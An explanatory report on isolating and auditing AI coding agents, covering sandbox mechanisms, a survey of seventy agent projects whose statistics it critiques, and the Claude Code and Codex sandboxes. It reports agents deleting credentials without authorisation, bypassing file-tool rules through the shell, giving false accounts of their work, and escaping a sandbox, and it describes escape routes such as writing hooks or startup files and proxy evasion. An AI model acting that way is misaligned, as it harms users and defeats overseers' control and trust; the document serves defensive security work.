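# Isolating and auditing the code and actions of AI agents

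## What isolation and audit mean when an agent runs code

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that carries out the actions the model specifies. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs programs and reads their output, sometimes for hundreds of steps before a person looks at the result. Isolation means limiting what those programs can reach, both on the machine where they run and over the network. Audit can mean keeping a trustworthy record of what the agent did, or checking whether the isolation works as its makers claim. Both practices predate AI agents, and operating systems have kept untrusted programs apart for decades. Agents differ in that they continually write new programs, often on a computer that someone also uses for other work.

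Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test fails because the machine lacks a package, a bundle of code that strangers wrote and published. The agent installs the package and runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the project works. The developer's home directory on the same machine contains a secret key that gives anyone who has it access to the company's servers.

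### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so an agent framework, often called a harness, gives the model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The framework first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in a prescribed format that names a tool and its arguments. For the failing test, the first call might name the shell (the program that runs typed commands) with the command `pytest`. The framework runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains an error message about a missing package, and the model requests `pip install`. The loop ends when the model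 replies without a tool call.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) contains a complete agent loop in 18 lines of code, including a cap on the number of rounds. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 7 rely mainly on a plain loop like this. Others use fixed pipelines, phased workflows or a search through alternative attempts.

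*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains why the loop, though small, is hard to secure. The output of each command goes back into the prompt, so any text that a command prints can influence the next command. The model also picks its tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can review the agent's behaviour beforehand as they would an ordinary program's.

### Generated code and ready-made tools

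Some tool calls only invoke a function that the framework's developers wrote, such as one that reads a file whose name the model supplies. Other calls pass the shell a command or script that the model wrote, and the shell runs it along with every program it starts. Installing a package and running tests both work this way, and they also run the package's own code, which neither the model nor the framework's developers wrote.

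Frameworks often put the sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, around the shell alone. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a similar gap. The sandbox is off by default, and when turned on it covers shell commands but not the built-in file and web tools or local MCP servers. Forbidding sandboxed commands to read the directory with the key therefore does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it, because a separate permission rule governs that tool. Likewise, a list of allowed internet domains for sandboxed commands does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages.

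An agent can also use the shell to get around a rule on its built-in tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that this was possible in 77 of them. For example, when the framework refused to read a file through its own tool, the agent could print the same file with the command `cat`. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the built-in tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

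One remedy is to put everything behind a single boundary. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a virtual machine. By contrast, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) framework for testing what models can do, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that this keeps the framework away from the untrusted code, though the institute sees a future risk that a sandboxed agent will attack Inspect's own code from within. Some tools also run outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, notes that cutting off a container's network does not affect the web search tool, which never runs in the container.

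### Three reasons to distrust the code

The most ordinary reason is that models make mistakes. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model took an action that did not match the user's intent in 130 cases and failed to follow explicit instructions in 56, with some cases counted in both groups. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. Because people write such reports after they notice damage, the counts are a poor measure of how often agents go wrong.

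For *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks, ran four coding agents on them about 7,500 times in all, and counted the runs in which the agent did something the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk files and the only copy of the project's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took unauthorised actions in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues, did so in 0.2 to 4.5 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent across the frameworks, so the software around the model seems to matter at least as much as the model. These rates come from tasks with a trap in them, and ordinary work presumably contains fewer traps.

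In prompt injection, a model mistakes text in a web page, file or message for an instruction and follows it. For example, the new package's documentation could tell the agent to print the secret key "for debugging". Injection accounts for only 21 of the 290 reports, but that may well be an undercount, since users can't report a stolen key if they don't notice the theft. An attacker who controls the package may not need to fool the model. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's key and alters the shell's settings. The framework's approval prompt shows only the build command.

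The remaining reason is that a model may pursue an aim its operators did not set. UK AISI lists this among the things hard to predict when testing an agent, although when it released the toolkit it said its primary concern was accidental damage to infrastructure. In 2026, agents from OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites that incident as a sign of how complicated it is to sandbox powerful agents.

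Prasakis argues that the designer of a sandbox should assume that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside it, whatever causes it to misbehave. Podala Narasimha makes the same assumption and concludes that the model can never count as a security boundary. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a review of 39 papers, makes the case for this view. Even a perfectly well-behaved model can run a dangerous command if nothing around it prevents that, and a prompt injection achieves nothing if the system refuses the resulting action. This seems right as a default, though the cause does affect how strong the boundary has to be. A confused model damages whatever it can reach but does not usually look for flaws in the operating system, whereas an attacker might, and so might a capable model with an aim of its own.

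### The kernel and the two boundaries

A running program, called a process, cannot access the disk or the network card directly. To open a file or a connection, it makes a request, called a system call, to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. It checks the request against its rules and then performs or refuses it.

Suppose that the test suite loads the new package and the package tries to open the file with the key. The kernel checks which user account the process belongs to. The agent runs under the developer's account, and the developer may read the key, so the kernel opens the file. The file permissions have worked as designed, because they separate one user from another but do little to separate a user from the programs that the user runs. A sandbox adds limits on what those programs can access.

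It has two boundaries to hold. One lies between the sandbox and the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs, and protects the host's files and programs from the code. The other lies between the sandbox and the network. It keeps data inside the sandbox from leaving, and it also protects strangers, since hostile code could use the developer's machine to attack other people's. (UK AISI's testing guidance adds a third restriction, on which tools the model gets in the first place.)

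The file and network boundaries depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the user's keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, code that can write to the shell's startup script can make its own commands run later outside the sandbox.

Both boundaries depend on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. It can include many components. Podala Narasimha, writing about agents on Kubernetes (a system that manages containers across many machines), includes its control software, each machine's kernel, the software that runs the containers, the policy engines that check each proposed action against rules, the gateway that relays tool calls and the service that establishes identities.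 Podala Narasimha excludes the model, its prompt and the code it generates.

Isolation mechanisms differ in what separates the agent's code from the host. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, but it shares the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough to let code escape. A microVM, a small and fast-starting virtual machine, has its own kernel. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host.

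The example of the failing test leads to three questions about any sandbox. Can the code read the key? Can it send data to an unapproved address? What must fail before it controls the host?

A stronger mechanism improves the answer to the last question but may not change the answers to the other two. If the developer copies the key into a microVM and leaves its network open, a malicious package can steal the key about as easily as with no sandbox. Podala Narasimha cites an observation, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm typically requires an agent session to combine untrusted input, access to something sensitive and a way to communicate with the outside or change things there. The failing-test example has all three. Removing any one of them sharply limits the damage, but here the developer cannot simply cut the network, because the agent needs it to fetch the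 package.

### Two meanings of audit

A developer who comes back to find the test passing may want to know what happened in the meantime. An audit trail, a record of the agent's actions that others can examine later, is meant to provide that information. The natural place to start is the framework's own log, which *Inference after coding agents* (2026) defines as the record of all messages, tool calls and results in a run. The log would show that the agent ran `pip install` and what the installer printed, but not necessarily that an installation script opened the key.

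The agent's summary of its own work is even weaker evidence. Among the harmful cases where the agent's reaction is known, Zhong and colleagues found that it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent and gave a false account in 11 percent. To score their runs, Qu and colleagues had to intercept shell commands, collect each agent's stream of events (because the built-in tools never pass through the shell) and compare the files before and after. Even a complete record has limited value if the code under suspicion could have edited it, which is why there is demand for a tamper-evident trail, in which others can detect any later change.

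The other kind of audit examines the environment and can be done even if no agent has ever run in it. This audit, called an assurance evaluation, checks whether an isolation mechanism does what its makers promise. Independent assessors may review and test the mechanism, or engineers may use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification.

Writers on agents sometimes use "audit" to mean records alone. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, concludes from seventy agent projects that "high-assurance audit" is rare, using the phrase to refer to the quality of the logs. Full audit, as used below, requires both a tamper-evident audit trail and an assurance evaluation of the environment. From the trail alone, the developer might learn exactly how the key left the machine, but only after it had left. The evaluation would establish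 what the agent could not have done, but the developer would still need the trail to find out what it did.

### Strength and assurance

A boundary's strength is separate from how thoroughly anyone has examined it. SideKernel, Prasakis's sandbox, runs the agent in a microVM, which is a strong mechanism, but the argument for its security is architectural. The 23 tests that compare it with rival products concern usability, such as how well they share files with the host. A weak boundary can also be certified, because a certificate attests only that a product meets a stated set of claims, and those claims may be modest. They might, for instance, hold only if nobody on the machine is actively hostile.

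There is also little direct evidence for ranking the mechanisms. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The table below therefore ranks them roughly, by what stands between the code and the host. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not settle how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, the macOS mechanism that enforces rules inside the shared kernel. Unlike the other rows, the last one keeps the boundary of the row above and adds assurance to it. Most current projects rank well below that row. About three quarters of the seventy that Wei examined use separate processes or containers.

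| Isolation level | What separates the code from the host | What must fail before the code controls the host |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the code runs with the user's own rights | Nothing, for whatever the user's account can reach |
| Separate process | The host's kernel, sometimes with extra rules on files and network | The rules, or the host's kernel |
| Container | The host's kernel, which gives a group of processes its own view of files and network | The container's configuration or software, or the host's kernel |
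| Language runtime, such as WebAssembly | A program that runs the code and offers it only chosen functions | The runtime |
| Interposed kernel, such as gVisor | A second kernel, itself an ordinary program, that handles the code's system calls | The interposed kernel, and then the host's defences around it |
| Separate kernel | A virtual machine or microVM | The virtual machine monitor or the hardware |
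| Separate kernel with a proof | A virtual machine, with a machine-checked proof about the software that confines it | An assumption behind the proof, or a component that the proof leaves out |

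## How seventy agent projects isolate and record execution

Most agent projects isolate the code they run in some way, but very few keep a record that would reveal later tampering. Wei's April 2026 study of 70 public agent projects provides the widest count of both. Its basic totals look usable, but some of the statistics built on them are impossible, and the study covers only one of the two kinds of audit.

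### How Wei read the projects

Wei searched GitHub and similar sites for phrases such as "AI agent", "harness" and "vibe coding", followed references from one project to the next, and froze the list on 23 March 2026. To be included, a project normally needed more than about 500 lines of code and some infrastructure beyond a prompt sent to a model. Of the seventy projects, 67 are open-source repositories. Wei studied the other three from whatever material was public, including a leaked snapshot of Claude Code's source.

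AI agents followed a fixed protocol to examine 14 aspects of each project, such as its sandboxing and safety rules, and pointed out files that seemed relevant. Human researchers checked those files and made the final judgments. In large projects, they could read a sample of the code as long as they declared which parts. People then rechecked 15 projects and initially agreed with the existing coding on 94 percent of fields.

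The 94 percent agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it pools every field, including how projects manage memory and plan their work, so agreement on isolation and audit alone could be higher or lower. Wei does not report how much agreement would arise by chance, and keeps the coded dataset private, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

The choice of projects also affects the percentages. Community developers lead 64 of the seventy projects, and 16 are variants or relatives of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine with access to files, email and other accounts. Each project counts once, so a 600-line hobby tool has the same weight as Claude Code. The percentages therefore describe what developers were publishing in March 2026, which may differ a good deal from what most people use or what companies run privately.

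### Isolation

Wei gives the isolation and audit results only as percentages. The table adds the nearest whole numbers of projects.

| Feature | Category | Share of projects | Projects out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None | 17% | 12 |
| Isolation | Separate process | 45% | 31 or 32 |
| Isolation | Container | 31% | 22 |
| Isolation | WebAssembly | 7% | 5 |
| Audit trail | None | 40% | 28 |
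| Audit trail | Basic logs | 35% | 24 or 25 |
| Audit trail | Structured | 20% | 14 |
| Audit trail | Tamper-evident | 5% | 3 or 4 |

A framework with no isolation runs the model's commands directly on the host with the user's full rights. With process separation, the largest category, the framework runs them in a child process and may limit its resources. A container also limits which files and parts of the network the commands can see. A runtime for WebAssembly, a format for portable programs, lets them call only chosen functions.

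A separate process protects mainly against accidents. If the test suite hangs, the framework keeps running and can kill it, and the kernel keeps the two programs' memory apart. But the child process normally runs under the same user account, so in the failing-test example a malicious package could still read the developer's secret key and send it out. It could also change the framework's settings or delete its log if that account has write access to them.

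Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related weakness in OpenClaw and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, all of which are on Wei's list. In each agent, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over the input-processing code therefore needs no further privileges to interfere with the file checks. An operating system avoids this by having the kernel check permissions, because the kernel has privileges that ordinary programs lack.

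The process category also includes very different designs. Rombaut found that Codex CLI uses operating-system features to restrict which files and network connections a command can reach, while mini-swe-agent, which is minimal by design, starts a new subshell for each command. Wei has no category for operating-system sandboxes, so both designs would presumably count as process separation. Some of the 45 percent may therefore have stronger confinement than process separation alone provides. Wei also classified Codex from public descriptions, even though OpenAI publishes its source code.

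Wei also has no category for virtual machines. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) write in *KAIROS* that agents increasingly run in sandboxes and virtual machines, and their own system puts the agent in a microVM. Wei's figures can't show how many of the 70 projects, if any, did the same.

Container use is similar in Rombaut's smaller sample of 13 coding agents, where five run commands in Docker containers and three run them in the local shell with no sandbox. Rombaut also classifies some designs as isolation even though they only make changes easier to undo. Cline, for example, saves the project's files to a separate Git repository after each tool call, so the user can roll back a bad edit. The user could also restore a deleted file this way, but could not undo the leak of a key already sent off the machine.

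### Audit trails

A basic log of an agent's actions might contain a line of text recording that it ran `pip install`. A structured trail also stores the time, the user's identity and details of the operation in separate fields, so an investigator can search for every command run under one account within a given hour. A tamper-evident trail adds cryptography that exposes later changes. Wei does not name the three or four projects that have one.

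Those counts are approximate. All four audit shares are multiples of five, while some of Wei's other tables, such as the one on tools, give exact counts and percentages to one decimal place. To the nearest percent, no whole number of projects out of 70 gives 35 or 5 percent, or the 45 percent reported for separate processes. The errors may be no larger than about one project, which hardly matters for the 40 percent with no audit trail but matters more for the 5 percent category, which contains only three or four projects.

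A project with no audit trail may still save its conversations, since the model needs earlier messages to continue its work. How much evidence this leaves depends on how the framework shortens conversations that are too long to fit in a prompt. According to Rombaut, Aider overwrites old messages with a summary. OpenHands keeps the original events and adds markers for what the framework should leave out of the next prompt.

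The borders between Wei's categories are also somewhat unclear. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes how OpenClaw saves a transcript of each agent's session in a machine-readable text format. Wei defines each audit category in about a line, so this kind of transcript could arguably count as either a basic log or a structured audit trail.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later applied a stricter test to 16 frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands from Wei's list. It used language models to assess whether an outsider could check each framework's record without trusting the software that wrote it. None passed. Three kept a log that the framework only adds to, and the other thirteen did not. A model from another company matched 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

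Dai and colleagues' zero is compatible with Wei's 5 percent. If a framework cryptographically seals its own log, Wei could count the log as tamper-evident, but Dai and colleagues would reject it because the framework could write a false entry and then seal it. Records that outsiders have good reason to trust may therefore be even rarer than Wei's figure implies.

Wei's published tables report isolation and audit trails separately, so they don't show whether the few projects with tamper-evident trails are among the best isolated of the 70 or the worst. More importantly, the audit field covers only logging, so the study provides no evidence on how common assurance evaluations are.

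### Containers, policy engines and an impossible statistic

Wei reports that all of the projects with container isolation had a policy engine, compared with 23 percent of the rest. It makes sense to combine the two. As Hempel and colleagues point out, policy rules that check tool calls do not cover what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs, whereas the script's file and network operations still have to cross the boundary of a sandbox. Isolation alone is not enough either, because an agent under the influence of a prompt injection can do harm with access that it legitimately has, so the system still needs a way to decide which of the possible actions to allow.

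KAIROS makes those decisions at the boundary of the microVM. It releases operations its rules clearly permit, refuses those they forbid, and holds doubtful ones while the agent keeps working on a provisional copy. A language model or a person later decides the doubtful cases, with more evidence about what the agent did next. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, KAIROS cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A stricter version, which refused everything the rules did not clearly permit, was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks.

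So the pairing that Wei found is plausible, but the statistics reported for it are not. Wei uses two measures. Support is the share of all projects that have both features. Lift compares this share with what one would expect if the features were unrelated:

Lift = (share with both) ÷ (share with containers × share with policy engines)

A lift of 1 means the features appear together as often as they would by chance, and a lift of 2 means twice as often. Wei reports a support of 0.89 and a lift of 3.4.

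Only 31 percent of the projects use containers, so the support for having both a container and a policy engine cannot exceed 0.31. The support figure is still too high if every kind of isolation counts, because only 83 percent of the projects have any.

The lift fails as well. If all the container projects and 23 percent of the others have a policy engine, the overall share with one is:

(0.31 × 1.00) + (0.69 × 0.23) ≈ 0.47

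If all 22 projects with containers also have a policy engine, the lift is 0.31 ÷ (0.31 × 0.47), or about 2.1. The 33 projects with a policy engine would then be those 22 and 11 of the other 48. For the lift to reach 3.4, only 29 percent of all projects could have a policy engine. That is fewer than the 31 percent with containers, all of which supposedly have one.

The problem affects more than one figure. Wei reports a support of 0.62 for projects that build their tools around the Model Context Protocol and make those tools easy to discover, but only 14 percent of projects take that approach to tools. Wei also reports a support of 0.73 for projects that combine complex subagents (extra agents to which the main one delegates work) with sophisticated memory, but only 70 percent have subagents of any kind. These values do not match the study's own definition of support, and without the dataset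 nobody else can work out what Wei calculated.

The distributions of isolation and audit trails do not depend on these calculations, so they still hold, subject to the rounding problems already described. The contrast between 100 and 23 percent also holds, because both percentages fit whole numbers of projects and a lift of 2.1 is still a clear association.

There is some reason to doubt that the first figure is exactly 100 percent, though. Wei's codebook has no "policy engine" category, and the nearest one is approval logic that follows a policy. Rombaut describes containers as the primary safety mechanism in five agents, including OpenHands, which is also on Wei's list. A policy engine does not imply a sandbox. In the version Rombaut read, Gemini CLI has rules that allow a tool call, block it or ask the user, but it runs commands in the local shell.

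Wei also reports average security scores of 4.5 for projects with containers, 3.2 for those with separate processes and 2.1 for those with no sandbox. The codebook does not explain how to calculate the score. If the score includes points for isolation, as seems likely, projects with containers would score higher largely because of how the score is defined.

### Capability, safeguards and whether they work

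Wei found that projects did not reliably add protection as their agents became able to do more. Some frameworks gave agents broad power with only modest oversight, while the developers of others with narrow abilities took safety seriously from early on. Wei gives no figures for this finding and does not name the projects, so it rests on a reading of the cases. But a few clear exceptions are enough to make it true, and the faulty support values do not affect it.

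The study's safety labels are not test results. In a table of examples, Wei labels OpenClaw's safety "Enterprise", but Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. The count may exaggerate how insecure OpenClaw is, because a popular project attracts more people looking for flaws. But Pirch and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and the three similar agents, and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. They think well-established techniques from operating systems could fix many of the problems.

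*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) identifies ten security mechanisms across 40 coding agent frameworks and tests nine of them in six frameworks, measuring both successful attacks and completed tasks. Cutting off the network or making files read-only reduced successful attacks but made the agents substantially less useful. A list of permitted commands also reduced attacks, with little loss of usefulness. A list of forbidden commands came with a gain in usefulness. Letting the agent proceed without asking for approval made attacks more successful in all six frameworks.

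These effects varied between frameworks and tasks, and some attacks still succeeded through routes that a mechanism did not cover. Each row of Wei's table records only that a mechanism exists, so two projects in the same row could give their users quite different protection.

### What deployed products document

Wei's list consists mostly of community projects. The closest comparison for commercial products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications (including Claude Code), five work mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and thirteen automate business tasks. The researchers relied on public information and corrections from developers, and did not test the products.

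They found documentation of sandboxing or virtual machines for 9 of the 30, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Seven of the 13 business products let customers set up safeguards but had no documented sandboxing or containment. These companies in effect leave some of the safeguarding to customers, who may have no way to inspect the underlying system.

A company could run every session in a separate virtual machine and never mention it, so the Index distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed "none". The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some of the 21 products without a documented sandbox may therefore still have good isolation.

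The nine also differ in the strength of their defences. Claude Code's entry describes an optional sandbox for shell commands. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access from its terminal. Staufer and colleagues found no documented containment for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, beyond measures against prompt injection. Comet also gives users little chance to intervene once a task has begun. Security researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious web page could make Comet execute commands, and that a crafted link could extract data from connected services.

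Isolation is documented for 30 percent of the Index's products, and 38 percent of Wei's projects use containers or WebAssembly. The similarity probably means little, since Wei's study draws mainly on code and the Index on documents, and the Index leaves out agents that can only write software. Still, the two samples share only a few products, such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and neither gives much support to the idea that strong isolation is standard.

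The Index also records what users can see of an agent's work. Ten products provide detailed traces of actions, and six show a summary of the model's reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only notify users who reach a limit. The Index has no field for whether anyone could detect a change to a trace.

It does have a field for third-party testing, audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers), which Wei's study lacks. The researchers found no such information for 23 of the 30 products. Even a completed field may have little to do with isolation. Claude Code's entry cites a red-teaming benchmark for tool use from the report on the underlying model. That benchmark can show how the model behaves under attack, but not whether the sandbox would contain the agent if an attack succeeded.

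## The operating-system sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex don't need a container or a virtual machine to confine the commands they run, because macOS and Linux let one program start another with fewer rights than its own. The limits cover files and network addresses, so they give real protection against a malicious package. Still, the default settings let these commands read the developer's secret key, and several of the flaws researchers have found involve programs outside the sandbox.

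### How the operating system confines a command

When the model requests `pip install`, the framework turns the user's settings into restrictions and has the operating system run the command under them. OpenAI explains that child processes inherit these restrictions, so they also apply to the package's installation script and every program the script starts.

On macOS, both tools use Seatbelt, which checks each process against a list of rules called a profile. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts commands through the system tool `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that matches the sandbox mode the user chose. If a command such as pip then tries to write a file, both the ordinary file permissions and the profile have to allow it.

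Linux has no single equivalent, so the tools combine several mechanisms. The main one is bubblewrap, a small program that builds a restricted environment out of namespaces. A namespace, which containers also use, gives a process its own view of part of the system. In *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, Vaughan (2026) lists three kinds that Codex uses. A mount namespace determines which files the command sees and which it can change. A process namespace hides other programs running on the machine, and a network namespace gives the command a private network with no outside connection.

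Seccomp makes the kernel check each system call against a filter and refuse the ones the filter forbids. The filter can block whole types of request, such as opening a network connection, but it can't restrict access by file path. Landlock can do this with rules attached directly to a process, without creating namespaces. Vaughan describes Landlock as lighter but less comprehensive than bubblewrap.

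*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) described a Linux version of Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default and keeps Landlock as a legacy option. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap. Its optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Blocking them can matter a lot because some background services that listen on these sockets have far more power than the sandboxed command.

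Seatbelt and bubblewrap also differ in when they apply a rule. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the difference for its sandbox runtime, a separate tool that runs all of Claude Code inside the same kind of sandbox. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so a ban on editing certain configuration files also covers copies that appear during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the banned paths once, at launch, so the ban does not cover the configuration files of a project the agent downloads later.

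Sometimes the sandbox fails to start. Ubuntu restricts ordinary users from creating namespaces, which can stop bubblewrap from working. Codex then displays a warning. Claude Code by default runs the commands without a sandbox, but has a setting that makes it exit instead.

### How a proxy enforces a list of allowed addresses

Cutting a command off from the network is fairly easy for the kernel. Allowing `pypi.org`, where pip finds its packages, and nothing else is harder, because the kernel deals in numeric addresses rather than domain names. Both tools therefore offer a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on behalf of the commands inside. In Claude Code it works as follows:

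1. The sandbox removes every direct route to the network. On Linux the command gets a network namespace with no outside connection and a relay to the proxy, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets environment variables that tell programs to send their traffic through the proxy.
3. Pip asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`, and the proxy looks for that name in the lists of allowed and denied domains.
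4. If the name is on neither list, the command waits while the user decides. A plain "yes" lasts for the rest of the session.
5. The proxy looks up the numeric address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine, and otherwise passes the traffic on.

A program that ignores the environment variables gets no connection, so it cannot bypass the filter. As a result, most database drivers and plain `ssh` fail even when the user has allowed the host. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have unrestricted access to files and the network.

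The proxy filters connections by the domain name the program supplies, and by default it does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code may therefore be able to disguise its real destination. Filtering may also give little protection if an allowed domain is broad. A user who allows `github.com` lets the agent fetch code from there, but also gives malicious code a place to send data. An organisation can substitute its own proxy to decrypt and inspect traffic, but that proxy then has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to traffic that passes through it.

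In Codex, network access and the proxy are separate settings, and both are off by default. If the user turns on only network access, commands can reach any address, but if the proxy is also on, they can reach only the outside addresses the user has added to a list. OpenAI describes its check for misleading domain lookups as best-effort and advises users who expect that kind of attack to add controls lower in the network. OpenAI turns the proxy on for its own staff, with a short list of allowed domains and an explicit ban on `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text.

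### Defaults and coverage

The two makers chose different defaults, and the table shows what a user gets without changing any settings.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off; the other rows apply once the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | The current directory and temporary directories, except for protected folders |
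| What commands can read | Nearly the whole machine, credential files included | Files in general, unless the user denies certain paths |
| Network | No domain allowed in advance; the user decides about each new one | Off |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | A separate Windows sandbox |

Claude Code's built-in tools and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox. So do some plugins, as well as hooks, which are commands the user sets to run automatically at certain moments. These plugins and hooks run with the user's full access.

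The scope of the Codex sandbox is a little less clear. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes limits that apply to commands such as git and test runners as well as to the agent's own file operations, while Bolin describes a sandbox around the shell tool alone. For external tools, Codex relies on approvals. It always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that is labelled destructive, but this protects the user only if the tool's author labelled it honestly.

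Claude Code runs hooks outside the sandbox, so if a sandboxed command could add a hook, that hook would later run with full access. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its settings, hooks and list of MCP servers, even inside the directory where commands can otherwise write. It also blocks writes to shell startup files, editor settings and some Git files in that directory. Codex similarly makes the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only.

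Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work and recommends isolating the whole process instead. The sandbox runtime is the lightest way to do this, but Anthropic still calls it a research preview.

### The failing test inside the sandbox

If the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox without changing other settings and asks the agent to fix the failing test, the malicious package can still read the secret key, because the default rules limit where commands can write but hardly limit what they can read. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to block the key's file by name or turn on a broader ban on reading outside the project. Codex's default mode also restricts writes rather than reads, and OpenAI suggests a separate rule to keep local secrets unreadable.

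When a command needs a key, Claude Code can also give it a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real key when a request leaves for an approved host. The package could then use the key at that host but could not copy it. This depends on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic at the proxy. On macOS, the sandbox instead blocks the file that holds the key, so a tool that needs the file stops working.

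The proxy mostly determines whether the package can send the key to an unapproved address. In Claude Code, a request to the stranger's domain would prompt the user for approval, and in Codex the network is off. But the developer has to allow `pypi.org` to install the package, and Anthropic cautions that any sandbox with network access can leak data the agent can read. The key could also leak if the package prints it, because the output becomes part of the prompt and goes to the company that runs the model. No sandbox around the shell prevents this.

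Codex's cloud version instead installs packages in a setup phase with network access, then removes the configured secrets and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts work. However, a package's installation script runs during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available, so a package that was malicious from the start would still be dangerous.

To take control of the host from inside the sandbox, the package needs a flaw in the kernel, a gap in the sandbox's rules, or a trusted program outside the sandbox that acts on a file the package wrote. The kernel is exposed because sandboxed commands still send it system calls. The package needs none of these if the sandbox failed to start or the user agreed to run the command outside it.

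### Approval prompts

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code relied mainly on asking the user for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic found that people who click "approve" all day may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. OpenAI gives the same reason for Codex's sandbox. If the operating system limits what a command can do, the user doesn't need to judge each command.

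In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. Anthropic does not say how many people or tasks this covers, and the figure measures prompts rather than harmful actions. The reduction also depends on the mode. Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking in auto-allow mode, while regular mode applies the same limits but still sends every command through the normal permission process.

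Fewer prompts could also lead to more unauthorised actions. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, took far fewer unauthorised actions than the other agents. A sandbox would not have stopped the agent in their example from deleting the credentials, because the file was in a folder where the agent was supposed to work.

The remaining prompts matter more because many are requests to run a command outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again without restrictions. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In other modes, a second model approves or rejects the retry, or the command runs without review. If the user has added a rule to allow a command without a prompt, that rule also approves the unrestricted retry. The user can turn off these retries, but then some tools won't work at all.

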